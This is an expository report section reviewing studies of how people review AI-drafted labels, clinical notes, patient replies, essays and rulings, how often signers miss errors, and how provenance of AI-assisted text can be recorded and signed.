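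### Annotators who review suggested labels

Much of the data that researchers use to train and test AI comes from annotators, who read texts and label them. Their work resembles that of an official who ticks boxes on a form, and it is easy to study because many people can label the same text. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 410 annotators. In the main part, annotators labelled 200 excerpts from community conversations in New York about health and vaccination. They chose from 20 labels, such as mistrust of vaccines or the influence of family and friends, and five people labelled each excerpt.

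A control group worked without help. Other groups saw labels that GPT-4 had suggested, shown as a plain list of tags, a list of tags marked as AI-generated, or highlighted options on the form. For each excerpt, the researchers accepted a label if at least three of the five annotators chose it. Without suggestions, annotators gave 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had proposed. With suggestions, they gave 81% to 87%, depending on the format. The proportion that all five annotators chose rose from 8% without suggestions to 38% with highlighted options.

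The annotators took longer with suggestions, spending between 66 and 79 seconds per excerpt compared with 54 seconds without them, though part of the increase may come from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. They also passed simple comprehension checks as often as the control group. These results are evidence against the idea that people accept suggestions mainly to finish sooner. The annotators apparently read the excerpts and thought about them before agreeing with GPT-4.

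Their agreement changed what the data appear to show about the community. The control group found only four excerpts in which people said they based vaccine decisions on data, making this the rarest personal motive. Annotators who saw GPT-4's plain list of tags found 19, making it tied for second most common. An analyst could easily draw different conclusions from the two versions about why people got vaccinated, even though people had reviewed every label in both.

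Showing people GPT-4's suggestions also made the model appear more accurate. Its average F1, an accuracy score from 0 to 1, was 0.47 against the control group's labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Llama 3.1's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same comparison.

These numbers don't show that the assisted labels were worse. The task is subjective, and people who had worked on it alone often disagreed. GPT-4 may have pointed out themes that tired crowdworkers overlooked. But its labels agreed with Llama's only at 0.62, so they can't both have been right throughout, and people moved strongly towards whichever one they saw. Schroeder and colleagues caution that experts, or people who know the community, might be swayed less.

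### Shifts in what a text contains

A draft can more easily change the content of a reply or a report unnoticed than that of a list of labels. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) summarises a study by Chen and colleagues (*The Lancet Digital Health*, 2024). Six radiation oncologists answered simulated messages from cancer patients, in one stage on their own and in another with drafts from GPT-4. Two other doctors analysed the content of the replies.

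The assisted replies resembled GPT-4's drafts. Like the drafts, they were longer than the replies doctors wrote alone, and they varied less. The drafts also contained more patient education and fewer direct instructions. If a patient writes about a new symptom after radiotherapy, a doctor working alone might tell her in two lines to come in today, while a draft might explain at length what causes the symptom and when patients should seek help. If the doctor sends that explanation without telling her to come in, she may stay at home even if every statement in it is correct. Chen's study was small and not randomised, so it can't show how often this would happen.

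Doctors in real clinics seem to keep more control. Hu and colleagues' review includes a study by Tai-Seale and colleagues of 10,679 replies to patients. Doctors with access to drafts took longer to read messages, spent the same time replying, and wrote longer replies. In the examples, they kept the draft's pleasantries and made substantive changes to the rest. In two other clinical programmes in the review, staff used only 12% and 20% of the available drafts. Unlike participants whose task is to edit a draft, staff can ignore one that is unsuitable.

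*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) examines content in three ways that deserve different amounts of confidence. The researchers first asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and randomly gave 55 of them access to a chatbot. About half of those 55 used it heavily. The share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher among heavy users than in the group without AI. Heavy users also found their essays less creative and less in their own voice, yet were just as satisfied with them.

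Heavy users chose how much to use the chatbot, and people with no firm view on money and happiness may be the ones who let it write their essay. The researchers randomised only access to the chatbot, so the safe comparison would be between everyone who had access and everyone who didn't. The 68.9% figure leaves out participants who had access but used it lightly.

Their second comparison avoids this problem. It uses 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. An expert had commented on each essay, and the student had then revised it. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the original essays and the same comments to three language models. The students had made small changes in many directions. The models made larger changes, mostly in the same direction, even when told to make only minimal corrections.

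In one example, a student had concluded that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". A model asked to correct the grammar dropped the "perhaps" and added "until we can implement them efficiently to truly reap their advantages". This changed the student's doubt about whether the technology is worth having into a question of timing. This is good evidence about the drafts that models produce, but nobody reviewed the models' versions, so it doesn't show how many of the changes a signer would have caught or rejected.

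The third comparison uses real peer reviews from ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference. The researchers picked about 9,000 papers that each had one review that a detection program classified as human and one it classified as AI-generated. The average score was 4.43 in the AI reviews and 4.13 in the human reviews. According to the paper's abstract, AI reviews score "a full point higher", but these averages differ by only 0.3 points.

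The reasons for the scores differed more. Human reviewers were 58% more likely to criticise a paper's clarity and 32% more likely to comment on its relevance. AI reviews were 136% more likely to discuss whether others could reproduce the work and 84% more likely to discuss whether it would scale up. This looks like an effect of the selection of facts, because an editor who reads AI reviews learns about different properties of a paper than one who reads human reviews.

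Comparing reviews of the same paper rules out that reviewers who used AI got better papers, but those reviewers may still have been less expert, more hurried or more lenient to begin with. An experiment at ICML 2026, another machine-learning conference, found an effect on scores close to zero, which suggests that differences between reviewers may explain much of the 0.3-point difference.

### Shifts in what the writer believes

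Experiments with opinionated writing assistants suggest that a signer who adopts a draft's position in the record tends to shift their private view toward it too. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others had an assistant that suggested text as they typed, which the researchers had configured to argue that social media is either good or bad.

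The assistant influenced the opinions expressed in the posts, as rated by 500 independent judges. It also influenced participants' answers to a survey afterwards, which they completed without its suggestions. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), a paper on predictive text, notes earlier findings that paragraph-long suggestions may influence writers more than shorter ones. This is relevant to signers because they usually receive a whole document.

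Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues continued this work in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026), with two preregistered experiments and 2,582 participants. After people wrote about societal issues with an assistant whose autocomplete suggestions favoured one side, their attitudes in a survey moved towards that side. They mostly didn't notice that the suggestions were biased or that their own views had changed. The researchers also tried warning people before or after they wrote, but Naaman told Scientific American that "nothing helped".

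According to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, the biased suggestions in these experiments changed people's opinions more than reading pre-written arguments did, which suggests that information alone doesn't explain the effect. The researchers attribute the difference to people partly writing the biased view themselves, since writing something can change what one believes. This mechanism is not among the four above, and it would apply more to signers who edit a draft than to those who approve it unread.

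A judge with a case file has more evidence to work from than someone with a casual opinion about social media. That evidence, the judge's training and the prospect of an appeal should all reduce the effect, though the experiments don't show by how much.

### Drafts that improved judgments or changed little

Some of the strongest trials found that AI suggestions helped. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, studied Los Angeles debt cases in which the defendant never responds and the court can rule for the creditor by default. Staff attorneys at the court have about four minutes to check each case against more than a dozen legal requirements. The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented any judgment and another 10% had inconsistencies that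 should have reduced the amount.

They then built an assistant that recommends whether the case meets each requirement and highlights the supporting passages in the original documents. In a randomised trial with 66 law students, those with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster. The largest gains were on requirements that involve a long search through the file, where the assistant cut errors by up to 62%. The researchers regard their estimate as conservative because law students in a study have more time than court staff, but hurried staff might also check the highlighted passages less carefully.

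*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a larger trial from medicine, a Swedish study of breast screening with 105,934 participants. Screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read each image. Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, and the rate of cancers that appeared between screening rounds was no worse. The trial compared whole procedures, so some of the benefit may come from how the AI distributed the reading work rather than from its effect on individual radiologists' judgment.

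In a colonoscopy trial with 685 patients, doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 54.8% of patients when software marked possible growths in real time and in 40.4% without it.

Access to GPT-4 made no clear difference to harder diagnostic reasoning in a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews. Doctors working through written cases scored 76% with access and 74% without, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors apparently made too little use of GPT-4, perhaps because they trusted their own first diagnosis or did not ask it the right questions. Signers who automatically receive a finished draft would not need to ask questions, so the result may not apply to them.

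The successful tools all make suggestions that are quick to check. A lawyer can read the highlighted passage, and a doctor can look at the marked spot. A diagnosis that depends on twenty facts at once is much harder to check. This may explain why drafts help with some tasks and not others, but the trials also differ in many other ways.

The largest experiment with judges, *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026), found benefits and no clear harm. It randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan to three groups. The first received a chatbot that could search Pakistani case law, along with training in its use. The second received the chatbot and a general course on technology and law, and the third received only the general course. Courts where more judges had both the chatbot and the training in its use resolved more cases, with an increase of 6.3% at the median level of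 exposure. Appeals per 1,000 resolved cases fell by less than 1% for a typical difference in exposure between districts.

The researchers also collected about 4,000 opinions that the judges had written before and after the trial began. A detection program classified more of the later text as AI-generated in both chatbot groups, though the estimate for judges with specific training was imprecise. Length and readability hardly changed. A language model compared each judge's earlier and later opinions and chose the later one in 59% of pairs for judges with the chatbot and specific training, and in 42% for judges without the chatbot. Two Pakistani lawyers who checked a sample agreed with the model about as often as with each other. The researchers detected no shift in gender or religious bias.

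These results are encouraging, but they are weak evidence about whether the chatbot changed who won. Judges submitted the opinions themselves as part of their course, and may have picked good ones. People may also decide not to appeal because of the cost, whatever they think of the ruling. And the training encouraged judges to use the chatbot to improve and summarise text, and discouraged them from having it write whole opinions. That kind of use would probably have only a small effect on verdicts, and the effect might be different in courts that start from complete drafts.

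### Good advice or any advice

A simple comparison of people with and without drafts can't show whether people reject the wrong suggestions or follow every suggestion, right or wrong. If an assistant is more accurate than its users, a group that follows every recommendation will improve, just as a group of careful checkers would. The law students' average gain is compatible with either behavior.

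To separate the two, an experiment has to measure accuracy with right drafts, wrong drafts and no draft (*r*, *w* and *u* in the formula above). It also needs a reference standard, the answers counted as correct, from people who never saw the draft. Worledge and colleagues used the majority view of three assistants who had each read the case file independently. If they had used labels from people who reviewed the AI's suggestions, they could have repeated the inflation that Schroeder and colleagues found.

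*Think Before You Accept* (2026) gives students eight AI suggestions for improving a proposal, four sound and four deliberately flawed. The flawed suggestions concern the same aspects of the proposal as the sound ones. The study measures judgment as the share of sound suggestions a student accepts minus the share of flawed ones they accept. A student who accepts all eight scores 0, the same as one who rejects all eight.

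Planted errors also help researchers control for the difficulty of a case. A real system tends to be wrong on hard cases, where people are also more likely to fail alone, so comparing its right and wrong suggestions partly measures difficulty. Researchers who write the suggestions can show some people a right one and others a wrong one for the same case. The Nottingham pilot instead accounted for difficulty by comparing each reader with and without AI on the same images.

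When a question has no correct answer, experimenters can give people opposing drafts. In Jakesch's experiment, researchers assigned each participant an assistant whose suggestions were either for or against social media. Both groups moved towards the view in their assistant's suggestions. This wasn't necessarily irrational, since there are decent arguments on both sides. But if officials behaved the same way, the outcome of a borderline application would depend on which software the office had bought.

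*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) catalogues further design choices for trials in working offices. In a parallel trial, each person works either always with AI or always without it, as in the Pakistani courts. In an interleaved trial, researchers randomly choose which cases each person handles with AI. Interleaving needs fewer officials, but what they learn from AI drafts can carry over to the cases they handle without them. In a pre-post design, everyone answers first alone and then with AI, like the officials who wrote down a first answer before opening each draft. However, *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* points out that people can anchor on their first answer.

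The same case can also come up more than once. *Better Together?* (2025) describes a child protection trial in which social workers saw an algorithm's risk score for some households but not others. The researchers randomised each household only once, when it first appeared, so social workers never saw a score for a household in the comparison group, even if someone reported it again.

An office that decides real people's cases can hardly plant wrong drafts to test its signers, so it has to wait for the system to make mistakes and find them by having someone decide a sample of cases independently. If the system is right 95% of the time, only about 50 of every 1,000 drafts will be wrong and can be used to study how signers respond to bad advice.

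## Whether signers catch errors in drafts, and what improves their review

Review works like a filter. Errors come in with the drafts, the signer removes some of them, and the rest end up in signed records:

errors signed = drafts × error rate × miss rate

The error rate is the average number of errors per draft, and the miss rate is the fraction of those errors that remain after review. Suppose a clinic sends 1,000 drafted replies to patients each month, one draft in 20 contains an error, and the doctors miss 60% of the errors. The clinic then sends out 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.6 = 30 errors a month.

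Halving either the error rate or the miss rate would reduce the number of errors sent from 30 to 15, but the two rates may not be independent. If new software halves the error rate, doctors who rarely see an error may check less carefully. If their miss rate rises to 80%, the clinic sends 20 errors. Even if they stopped checking, it would send 25, still fewer than the original 30. When doctors miss 60% of errors, software that makes 40% fewer errors prevents as many as their review catches.

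The formula counts a misspelt drug name and a missed emergency equally. It also doesn't count errors that signers introduce by changing correct text.

### How many errors signers miss

In a 2025 study in *npj Digital Medicine*, Joshua Biro and colleagues planted errors in drafted replies to patients and measured how often doctors missed them. *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, in Medical Economics, reports that 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 drafts, four of which contained serious errors. One draft misspelt a medication, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and the fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

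In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average. Each of the four errors got past at least 65% of them, and only one doctor corrected all four. Yet 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe to use.

Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the faulty drafts unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least 20% must have edited the draft and still left the error in. Edits are therefore weak evidence that the signer checked the draft properly. All the doctors worked from drafts, so the study can't show how many would have made the same mistakes without one.

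A study of older dictation software gives a much more favourable figure. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) followed 217 notes by 144 doctors. Professional transcriptionists corrected the software's output, and then the doctors reviewed and signed it. The share of notes with clinically significant errors fell from 63.6% to 7.8%, which O'Kane and colleagues cite as evidence that human review makes a meaningful difference.

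| Version of the notes | Clinically significant errors | Notes with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Software output | 468 | 63.6% |
| After the transcriptionist | 41 | 14.7% |
| After the doctor signed | 21 | 7.8% |

The transcriptionists corrected all but 9% of the significant errors, and the doctors missed roughly 50% of those that reached them. The doctors' miss rate in Biro's study was 67%, so the gap between the two groups of doctors is much smaller than the gap between the studies' headline figures.

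The transcriptionists probably did so well because comparing a text with a recording was their job, and because many of the errors were obvious. In one case, the software turned "follow up in 3 to 5 days" into "neck veins are evaluated". Language models rarely produce nonsense like that. The draft about the child's stomach bug presumably read like a sensible reply, and a doctor needed medical knowledge and some suspicion to see what was wrong with it.

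Signers may also catch more errors when they witnessed the events themselves. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes a draft that recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of six doctors removed the false statement, and the one who left it in was the least experienced. This was the only invented statement in 50 drafts, so the evidence is close to anecdotal.

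In the survey *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, clinicians reported verifying 70% of AI-drafted content on average. Those who trusted the tools more checked less, and those who had seen errors before checked more. Some may sensibly focus on the passages most likely to be wrong, but the survey results don't separate this from carelessness.

### Why omissions are harder to notice

A signer can compare a false statement in the draft with their memory or a source. To find an omission, they have to remember everything that belongs in the record and notice what is missing. They can therefore overlook that a note leaves out the cough patient's blood-pressure tablet when every sentence in it is true. A longer draft takes longer to check for false statements, but the time needed to check for omissions increases with the length of the conversation or case file.

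Omissions also seem to be more common than inventions. O'Kane and colleagues report invented content in 1.47% of the sentences in AI notes, and omissions affecting 3.45% of the sentences in transcripts. They class 44% of the inventions and 16.7% of the omissions as major. At those rates, a 30-sentence note of a 100-sentence conversation would contain on average about 0.2 major inventions and 0.6 major omissions.

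Biro's experiment gives only slight support to the idea that omissions are harder to catch. Five of the 20 doctors flagged the missed ketoacidosis, and at most seven flagged any one of the other errors, including the misspelt medication. With so few doctors, we can't tell whether the type of error mattered.

Some omissions are also harmless. The 50 emergency drafts had six omissions, and doctors who wrote notes on the same cases by hand left out the same items 58% of the time. An auditor who counted every difference between a conversation and a note as an error would exaggerate the risk.

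### What clinicians change, and why

*What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared drafts with final versions for 200 notes by 73 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine. Most of the 713 edited passages involved clinical facts. Tests and procedures were involved in 40.0% of the passages, symptoms in 30.3%, medication in 27.3% and diagnoses in 25.9%. Changes to terminology and style were much rarer. One clinician corrected "one pump" of an epilepsy drug to 500 mg. Others changed "due to" to "likely due to", or replaced a firm diagnosis with a suspicion after a negative test.

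These edits show that many signers read their drafts closely, but we can't use them to work out what share of errors signers missed, because an overlooked error leaves no edit to count. The researchers also chose only notes that clinicians had edited, and did not check whether the drafts or the final notes were correct.

The same team interviewed 30 clinicians for *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (2026). As reasons for editing, 17 mentioned the accuracy of the record, 25 mentioned legal or billing requirements, and 26 wanted notes that were more professional or quicker to read. Some errors came from confusion about who was speaking, as when a draft attributed a spouse's organ transplant to the patient. Clinicians also added "pertinent negatives" that the AI often left out, such as symptoms the patient had denied. These show which other diagnoses the clinician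 considered.

Several of the clinicians had changed how they talk during visits to prevent errors in the draft. For example, if a patient points to a rash, they say aloud that it is on the right arm. Some summarise the plan for each problem at the end of the visit. This reduces how often drafts contain errors, rather than how often clinicians miss them, and it may particularly help with omissions. The researchers warn that talking this way can make a visit less natural and, if clinicians use more jargon, harder for patients to follow.

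### How much editing a reply needs

Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, estimated how much work AI drafts leave for doctors. From 146,000 exchanges between patients and clinicians at a large rural US health system, they used about 144,000 to train models and drew test sets of 100 to 300 messages from the rest. A language model compared each AI draft with a reply that a clinician had written independently, and counted the sentences the clinician would have to add or delete. No doctor edited a draft in the study.

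The researchers conclude that the best drafts would reduce clinicians' edits by 25% to 26%, compared with deleting the whole draft and writing the reply from scratch. For example, if a doctor wants to send ten sentences and four of the AI draft's 20 sentences match, the doctor has to delete 16 sentences and write six, which makes 22 edits. Deleting the whole draft and writing all ten sentences would take 30 edits, so the reduction is 8 ÷ 30, or about 27%. But without a draft, the doctor would only have to write ten sentences. The draft saves the doctor from writing four of them but requires reading 20 and deleting 16.

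Dartmouth's announcement of the study, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, suggests that editing an AI draft may take longer than writing a reply. That is plausible but untested, since the researchers did not time anyone. Their method also assumes that doctors want to send exactly what they would have written alone, although many would accept a different reply that was good enough. When the researchers treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another, it saved only 24% of the edits. The best AI drafts were about as useful as a colleague's reply by this measure.

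More worryingly, small models without special instructions asked about symptoms in only 2% of their replies, while clinicians did so in 36%. The models offered a medical assessment in 89% of replies, compared with 34% for clinicians. In Dartmouth's example, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote about constant nausea. The AI suggested that her diet might need adjustment, while the physician asked if she could be pregnant. A missing question is harder to notice when a fluent answer takes its place. Training that targeted such gaps raised the share of drafts with symptom questions to 29%.

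### Deciding before seeing the draft

Signers who write down their own answer first have something to compare the draft with. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues) tested this with 70 doctors working through written diagnostic cases. One group saw a customised GPT-4's analysis first. The other answered alone, then saw the AI's analysis and could revise.

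Doctors scored 75% before they saw any AI analysis. The group that saw the AI analysis first had a final score of 85%, and the group that answered first had 82%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher.

This is weak evidence against answering first, because GPT-4 alone scored 87%, so following it would have raised the doctors' scores. The trial doesn't show which order is better when the draft is wrong, the situation the procedure is meant for. Fogliato's veterinary radiologists did follow the AI somewhat less when they answered first. Similarly, *First Impressions* (2026) found that AI summaries of user reviews influenced people most when they came before the reviews. People who had already read the reviews often didn't change their opinion.

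Signers who answer before seeing the AI's draft are probably also more likely to keep their own mistakes. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 cases in which a person's first answer differed from the AI's. People switched to the AI's answer 81.8% of the time when they were least confident in their own, and 35.9% when they were most confident. The link with confidence remained after the researchers accounted for whether the person and the AI were right, so a signer who is confident but wrong may reject a draft that would have helped.

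A signer's answer can also anchor the AI. Doctors in Everett's answer-first group had to give the AI their own answers along with the case. The AI's analysis was supposed to be independent, but it contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% in the AI-first group. An office that wants an independent second opinion should have the software produce its draft before giving it the signer's answer.

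Answering first took an average of 57 seconds longer per case, a difference that could be due to chance. Excluding six people who hadn't followed the instructions raised the difference to 92 seconds, or about 26 extra hours per 1,000 cases. That might be acceptable for a diagnosis or a ruling. For a long clinical note, it makes more sense to write only the conclusion and the most important facts first, since writing the whole note would defeat the purpose of the draft.

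### Showing sources and marking uncertain passages

Software can show the passage of the transcript or file that supports each sentence of a draft. Worledge and colleagues built an assistant for debt cases that highlighted passages in a similar way, and the law students who used it were faster and more accurate. It also recommended answers, so we can't tell from the trial how much the highlighted passages contributed. The transcriptionists' low miss rate is another hint that access to the source helps, though they also had more time and training for the task.

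Links from the draft to its sources mainly help signers catch false statements, because an omitted fact has no sentence to link from. To help them catch omissions, the software would need to highlight parts of the conversation that the draft doesn't use. A checklist could also help by turning some omissions into visible blanks. Guo and colleagues recommend a fixed routine that prioritizes details such as drug names, doses, test details and the certainty of diagnoses.

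Showing sources requires the institution to keep them at least until the signer has finished, which conflicts with deleting recordings quickly for privacy. Reading them also takes time. A source link that nobody opens may make a false sentence look better supported than it is.

Marking uncertain passages should show signers where to check most carefully, but signers can overlook even very obvious marks. In Zhou's study, transcriptionists typed question marks and a blank wherever they couldn't understand the recording, and the doctor was supposed to fill in the missing words. Sixteen of the 217 signed notes still contained such marks, and in three of them the missing word was clinically significant. We don't know how many marks the doctors resolved, so we can't calculate how often they missed one.

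Software could block signing until the signer has dealt with every mark. That would take more time, and signers who face many false warnings may start dismissing them automatically. Marks also make the unmarked text seem safe. If the model has high confidence in an error, the error will go unmarked, and marks elsewhere will draw the signer's attention away from it.

### Planting errors to test signers

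Planted errors let an institution estimate its own miss rate. Suppose an office plants 40 errors and its signers catch 28, or 70%. If they also correct 21 real errors in the same drafts, there were probably about 21 ÷ 0.7 = 30 real errors, and nine of them got through. This works only if the planted errors are about as hard to catch as the real ones, so an office that plants spelling mistakes would learn little about how often its signers miss errors in diagnoses.

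A handful of planted errors isn't enough to judge individuals. Even if each of the 20 doctors in Biro's study had a two-thirds chance of missing any given error, there would have been about a 22% chance that at least one of them caught all four. The doctor who did catch all four may have been unusually careful or just lucky.

Planting errors in drafts might also make signers more careful. Biro and colleagues suspect that their doctors relaxed because most of the drafts were fine, and the survey found that clinicians who had seen errors checked more. But neither study tested planting errors regularly, so this is still a conjecture.

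The main danger of testing signers with planted errors is that one reaches a real patient or claimant. To prevent this, the office would need software that reliably removes the errors after review, or it could use closed cases instead. With closed cases, signers may realise they are being tested and check more carefully than usual. Either way, staff spend paid time correcting errors that the office created.

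### Limiting volume

A signer with too many drafts can't review them properly, whatever the procedure. Clinicians in simulations needed 4.5 minutes per note, and at that rate 20 notes take an hour and a half. A doctor who signs 30 notes in an hour has two minutes for each. An institution could use figures like these to set a daily limit on drafts per signer.

The evidence on time pressure is mixed. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and again two weeks later with AI predictions. Half the images in each round had a time limit. The experts were more accurate overall with AI, but in about 7% of cases they abandoned a correct estimate for a wrong one after seeing a wrong prediction. This didn't happen more often under time pressure, but the resulting errors were larger, and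 the experts relied more on the AI.

A limit on volume might therefore make the worst errors less serious without making errors much rarer. It would also use up some of the time that drafts save, so the institution would have to hire more signers or accept delays. Taking drafts away from busy signers could make their work less accurate, since the AI in Rosbach's experiment also made up for some of the accuracy that experts lost when they had to hurry.

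## Recording origin while a text is being written

To calculate retention, or to find out which errors a signer missed, an office needs both the draft and the signed record, and it usually can't reconstruct the draft later. Xiao (2026) points out in *Who Asked for This?* that even two saved versions of a text may not show how one became the other. If "recieved" in one version is "received" in the next, someone may have corrected the word, or may have deleted it and generated a new one independently. Similarly, an official who wrote a decision and had an AI polish it can end up with much the same text as one who polished an AI's decision.

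### What writers remember

Asking signers later what came from an AI is a poor substitute for keeping the draft. In *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025), 184 people came up with 40 short ideas for solving problems such as ocean plastic waste, then wrote a sentence about each. They used a chatbot for half of the ideas and half of the sentences. About a week later, the researchers showed them the sentences and asked where each idea and sentence had come from. The table gives the estimated probability of a correct answer.

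| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| Chatbot | Person | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Person | Chatbot | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 79.3% | 89.2% |

The 37.7% is worse than guessing, which would give 50% because there were only two possible answers. People who had written up a chatbot's idea in their own words usually remembered the idea as theirs. Their average confidence was 80 out of 100, and they were if anything slightly more confident when they were wrong. An official who takes only the word "refuse" from an AI draft and writes all the reasons themselves could therefore sincerely tell an appeal body that the decision was their own.

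The participants had no stake in these ideas, and fewer than 10% guessed that the second session would test their memory. A judge would probably remember one difficult case better than they did, but a doctor who signs 20 notes a day and has to explain one of them a year later might well do worse.

### Tags and keystrokes

The simplest way to record origin is to label text as it is entered. In *Characterizing the Source of Text in Electronic Health Record Progress Notes*, Wang, Khanna and Najafi (2017) used a hospital system that recorded whether each character was typed by a clinician, copied from elsewhere or imported automatically, as with test results. In 23,630 notes by 460 clinicians, 18% of the text was typed, 46% copied and 36% imported. Most of the text in these notes was therefore not newly written, even before AI scribes.

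These tags record how each character got into the note, not who composed the text. A copied paragraph may be the doctor's own from yesterday or a colleague's from last year. An AI sentence that the doctor retypes is labeled "typed". If a doctor copies an AI-drafted paragraph from an earlier note into a new one, a system with only these three labels will label it "copied", and its AI origin is lost unless someone traces it back.

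Keystroke and revision logs store more of the writing process. Xiao mentions Inputlog, a research program that records keystrokes and revisions, and Grammarly Authorship, which separates typed, pasted and AI-assisted text in supported applications and can replay the writing. A replay shows whether a paragraph was typed over twenty minutes or pasted in at once. But someone can read an AI's answer on a phone and type it in, and an AI agent that controls the computer can do the typing.

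*HUMANLY* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a writing environment that tries to close some of these gaps. Whoever sets the task decides beforehand whether the writer may use a built-in AI assistant for chat, polishing, both or neither. The software then logs typing, deletions, pastes, AI assistance and every time the writer leaves the window. At the end it produces a certificate with the rules that applied, statistics on typed, pasted and AI-assisted text, and a replay of the writing. A digital signature on selected parts of the certificate lets readers detect later changes to those parts.

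The software also uses typing rhythm to estimate whether a person or a program was typing. Zhu and colleagues tested this on 17 texts from people and 20 from an AI agent that operated the browser. The detector flagged 17 of the agent's texts and none of the human ones. With so few human texts, that result is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 16%. An office with thousands of honest signers would need a much larger test before it accused anyone.

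Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a writer can still copy out or dictate text from another device. If the writer leaves the window, the log records that they left but not where they went.

### Linking an instruction to the words it changed

A keystroke log doesn't explain why a passage changed. Xiao's system, Reactant, records this for people who have an AI agent edit their documents:

1. The writer puts a request, such as "shorten", next to the passage it concerns.
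2. The software saves the exact request and the document as it stands.
3. The agent makes the change and submits a list of the words it added, deleted or transformed.
4. The software checks that this list turns the old version into the new one, and stores the request, the list and both versions.

A reader can later click on a word and see the request that introduced it. This is the most useful of these methods for estimating idea share, because the saved request helps show whether a reason came from the writer or the agent.

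Xiao calls the list "verified", but this means only that it matches the saved versions. The system still relies on the agent's own account to tell whether a new word corrects an old one or independently replaces it. Changes made between requests have no explanation. The introduction to Xiao's paper has 62 saved versions: the starting text, 38 from requests and 23 from changes outside the system. Those 23 could contain the author's own typing or text pasted from another chatbot.

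Three of Xiao's colleagues used the system for over four months. One traced a puzzling passage in a paper written with a student to an instruction that was too vague and had also led the agent to change another file. This is anecdotal, but a supervisor or an appeal body might likewise ask where a passage in a record came from.

### Signed metadata and marks in software

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry standards group, has a format that attaches the evidence to the file, whereas the methods above keep it in the system where the text was written. A program that creates or edits a file adds a signed statement of what it did, for example that a generative model produced the content, along with a hash, a kind of fingerprint of the content. Anyone who receives the file can check whether the content still matches the hash.

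A signed statement of origin in a file's metadata could work for a ruling that a court publishes as a PDF. It works less well for a clinical note, because hospitals often copy text from one database to another and the statement stays behind in the original file, so missing metadata doesn't show whether AI was used. Valid metadata proves which program or organisation signed the statement, but the statement can be false or incomplete.

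Software developers have a simpler custom. They save their work in commits, which are sets of changes with an author's name, a time and a message, and some AI coding tools add their name as co-author. The history shows which commit last changed each line, but the co-author mark usually applies to the whole commit, so it doesn't separate the AI's lines from the developer's. Xiao notes that one commit can also contain the results of several instructions. A developer can remove the mark before sharing the work, and code pasted from a chat window never gets one.

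### A layered signature, step by step

*ClawXiv* (Kornai, 2026) proposes a way to sign research papers that would also suit other records. The commands for it are still planned, but the cryptography is standard. The method could work as follows for the note about the woman with the cough.

1. **Store the draft.** The software saves the AI's draft with the name of the model and the time. From then on, nobody may change this version.
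2. **Calculate its hash.** *H* = SHA-256(draft). The result is a string of 64 characters that any computer can recalculate from the draft. Changing a single letter produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to write another text with the same hash.
3. **Store the changes.** The doctor notices that the blood-pressure tablet is missing, adds it, and changes "viral cough" to "cough, possibly caused by new tablet". The software saves these changes as *D*.
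4. **Sign both.** The doctor's private key produces a signature over *H*, *D* and the time, joined end to end. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only someone with the private key can produce it.
5. **Approve the whole.** A final signature covers the draft, the changes and the first signature.

An auditor can recalculate the hash, apply the changes to the draft, compare the result with the note on file and check both signatures. If someone at the hospital has since added the tablet to the stored draft, to make the AI look more careful than it was, the hash no longer matches.

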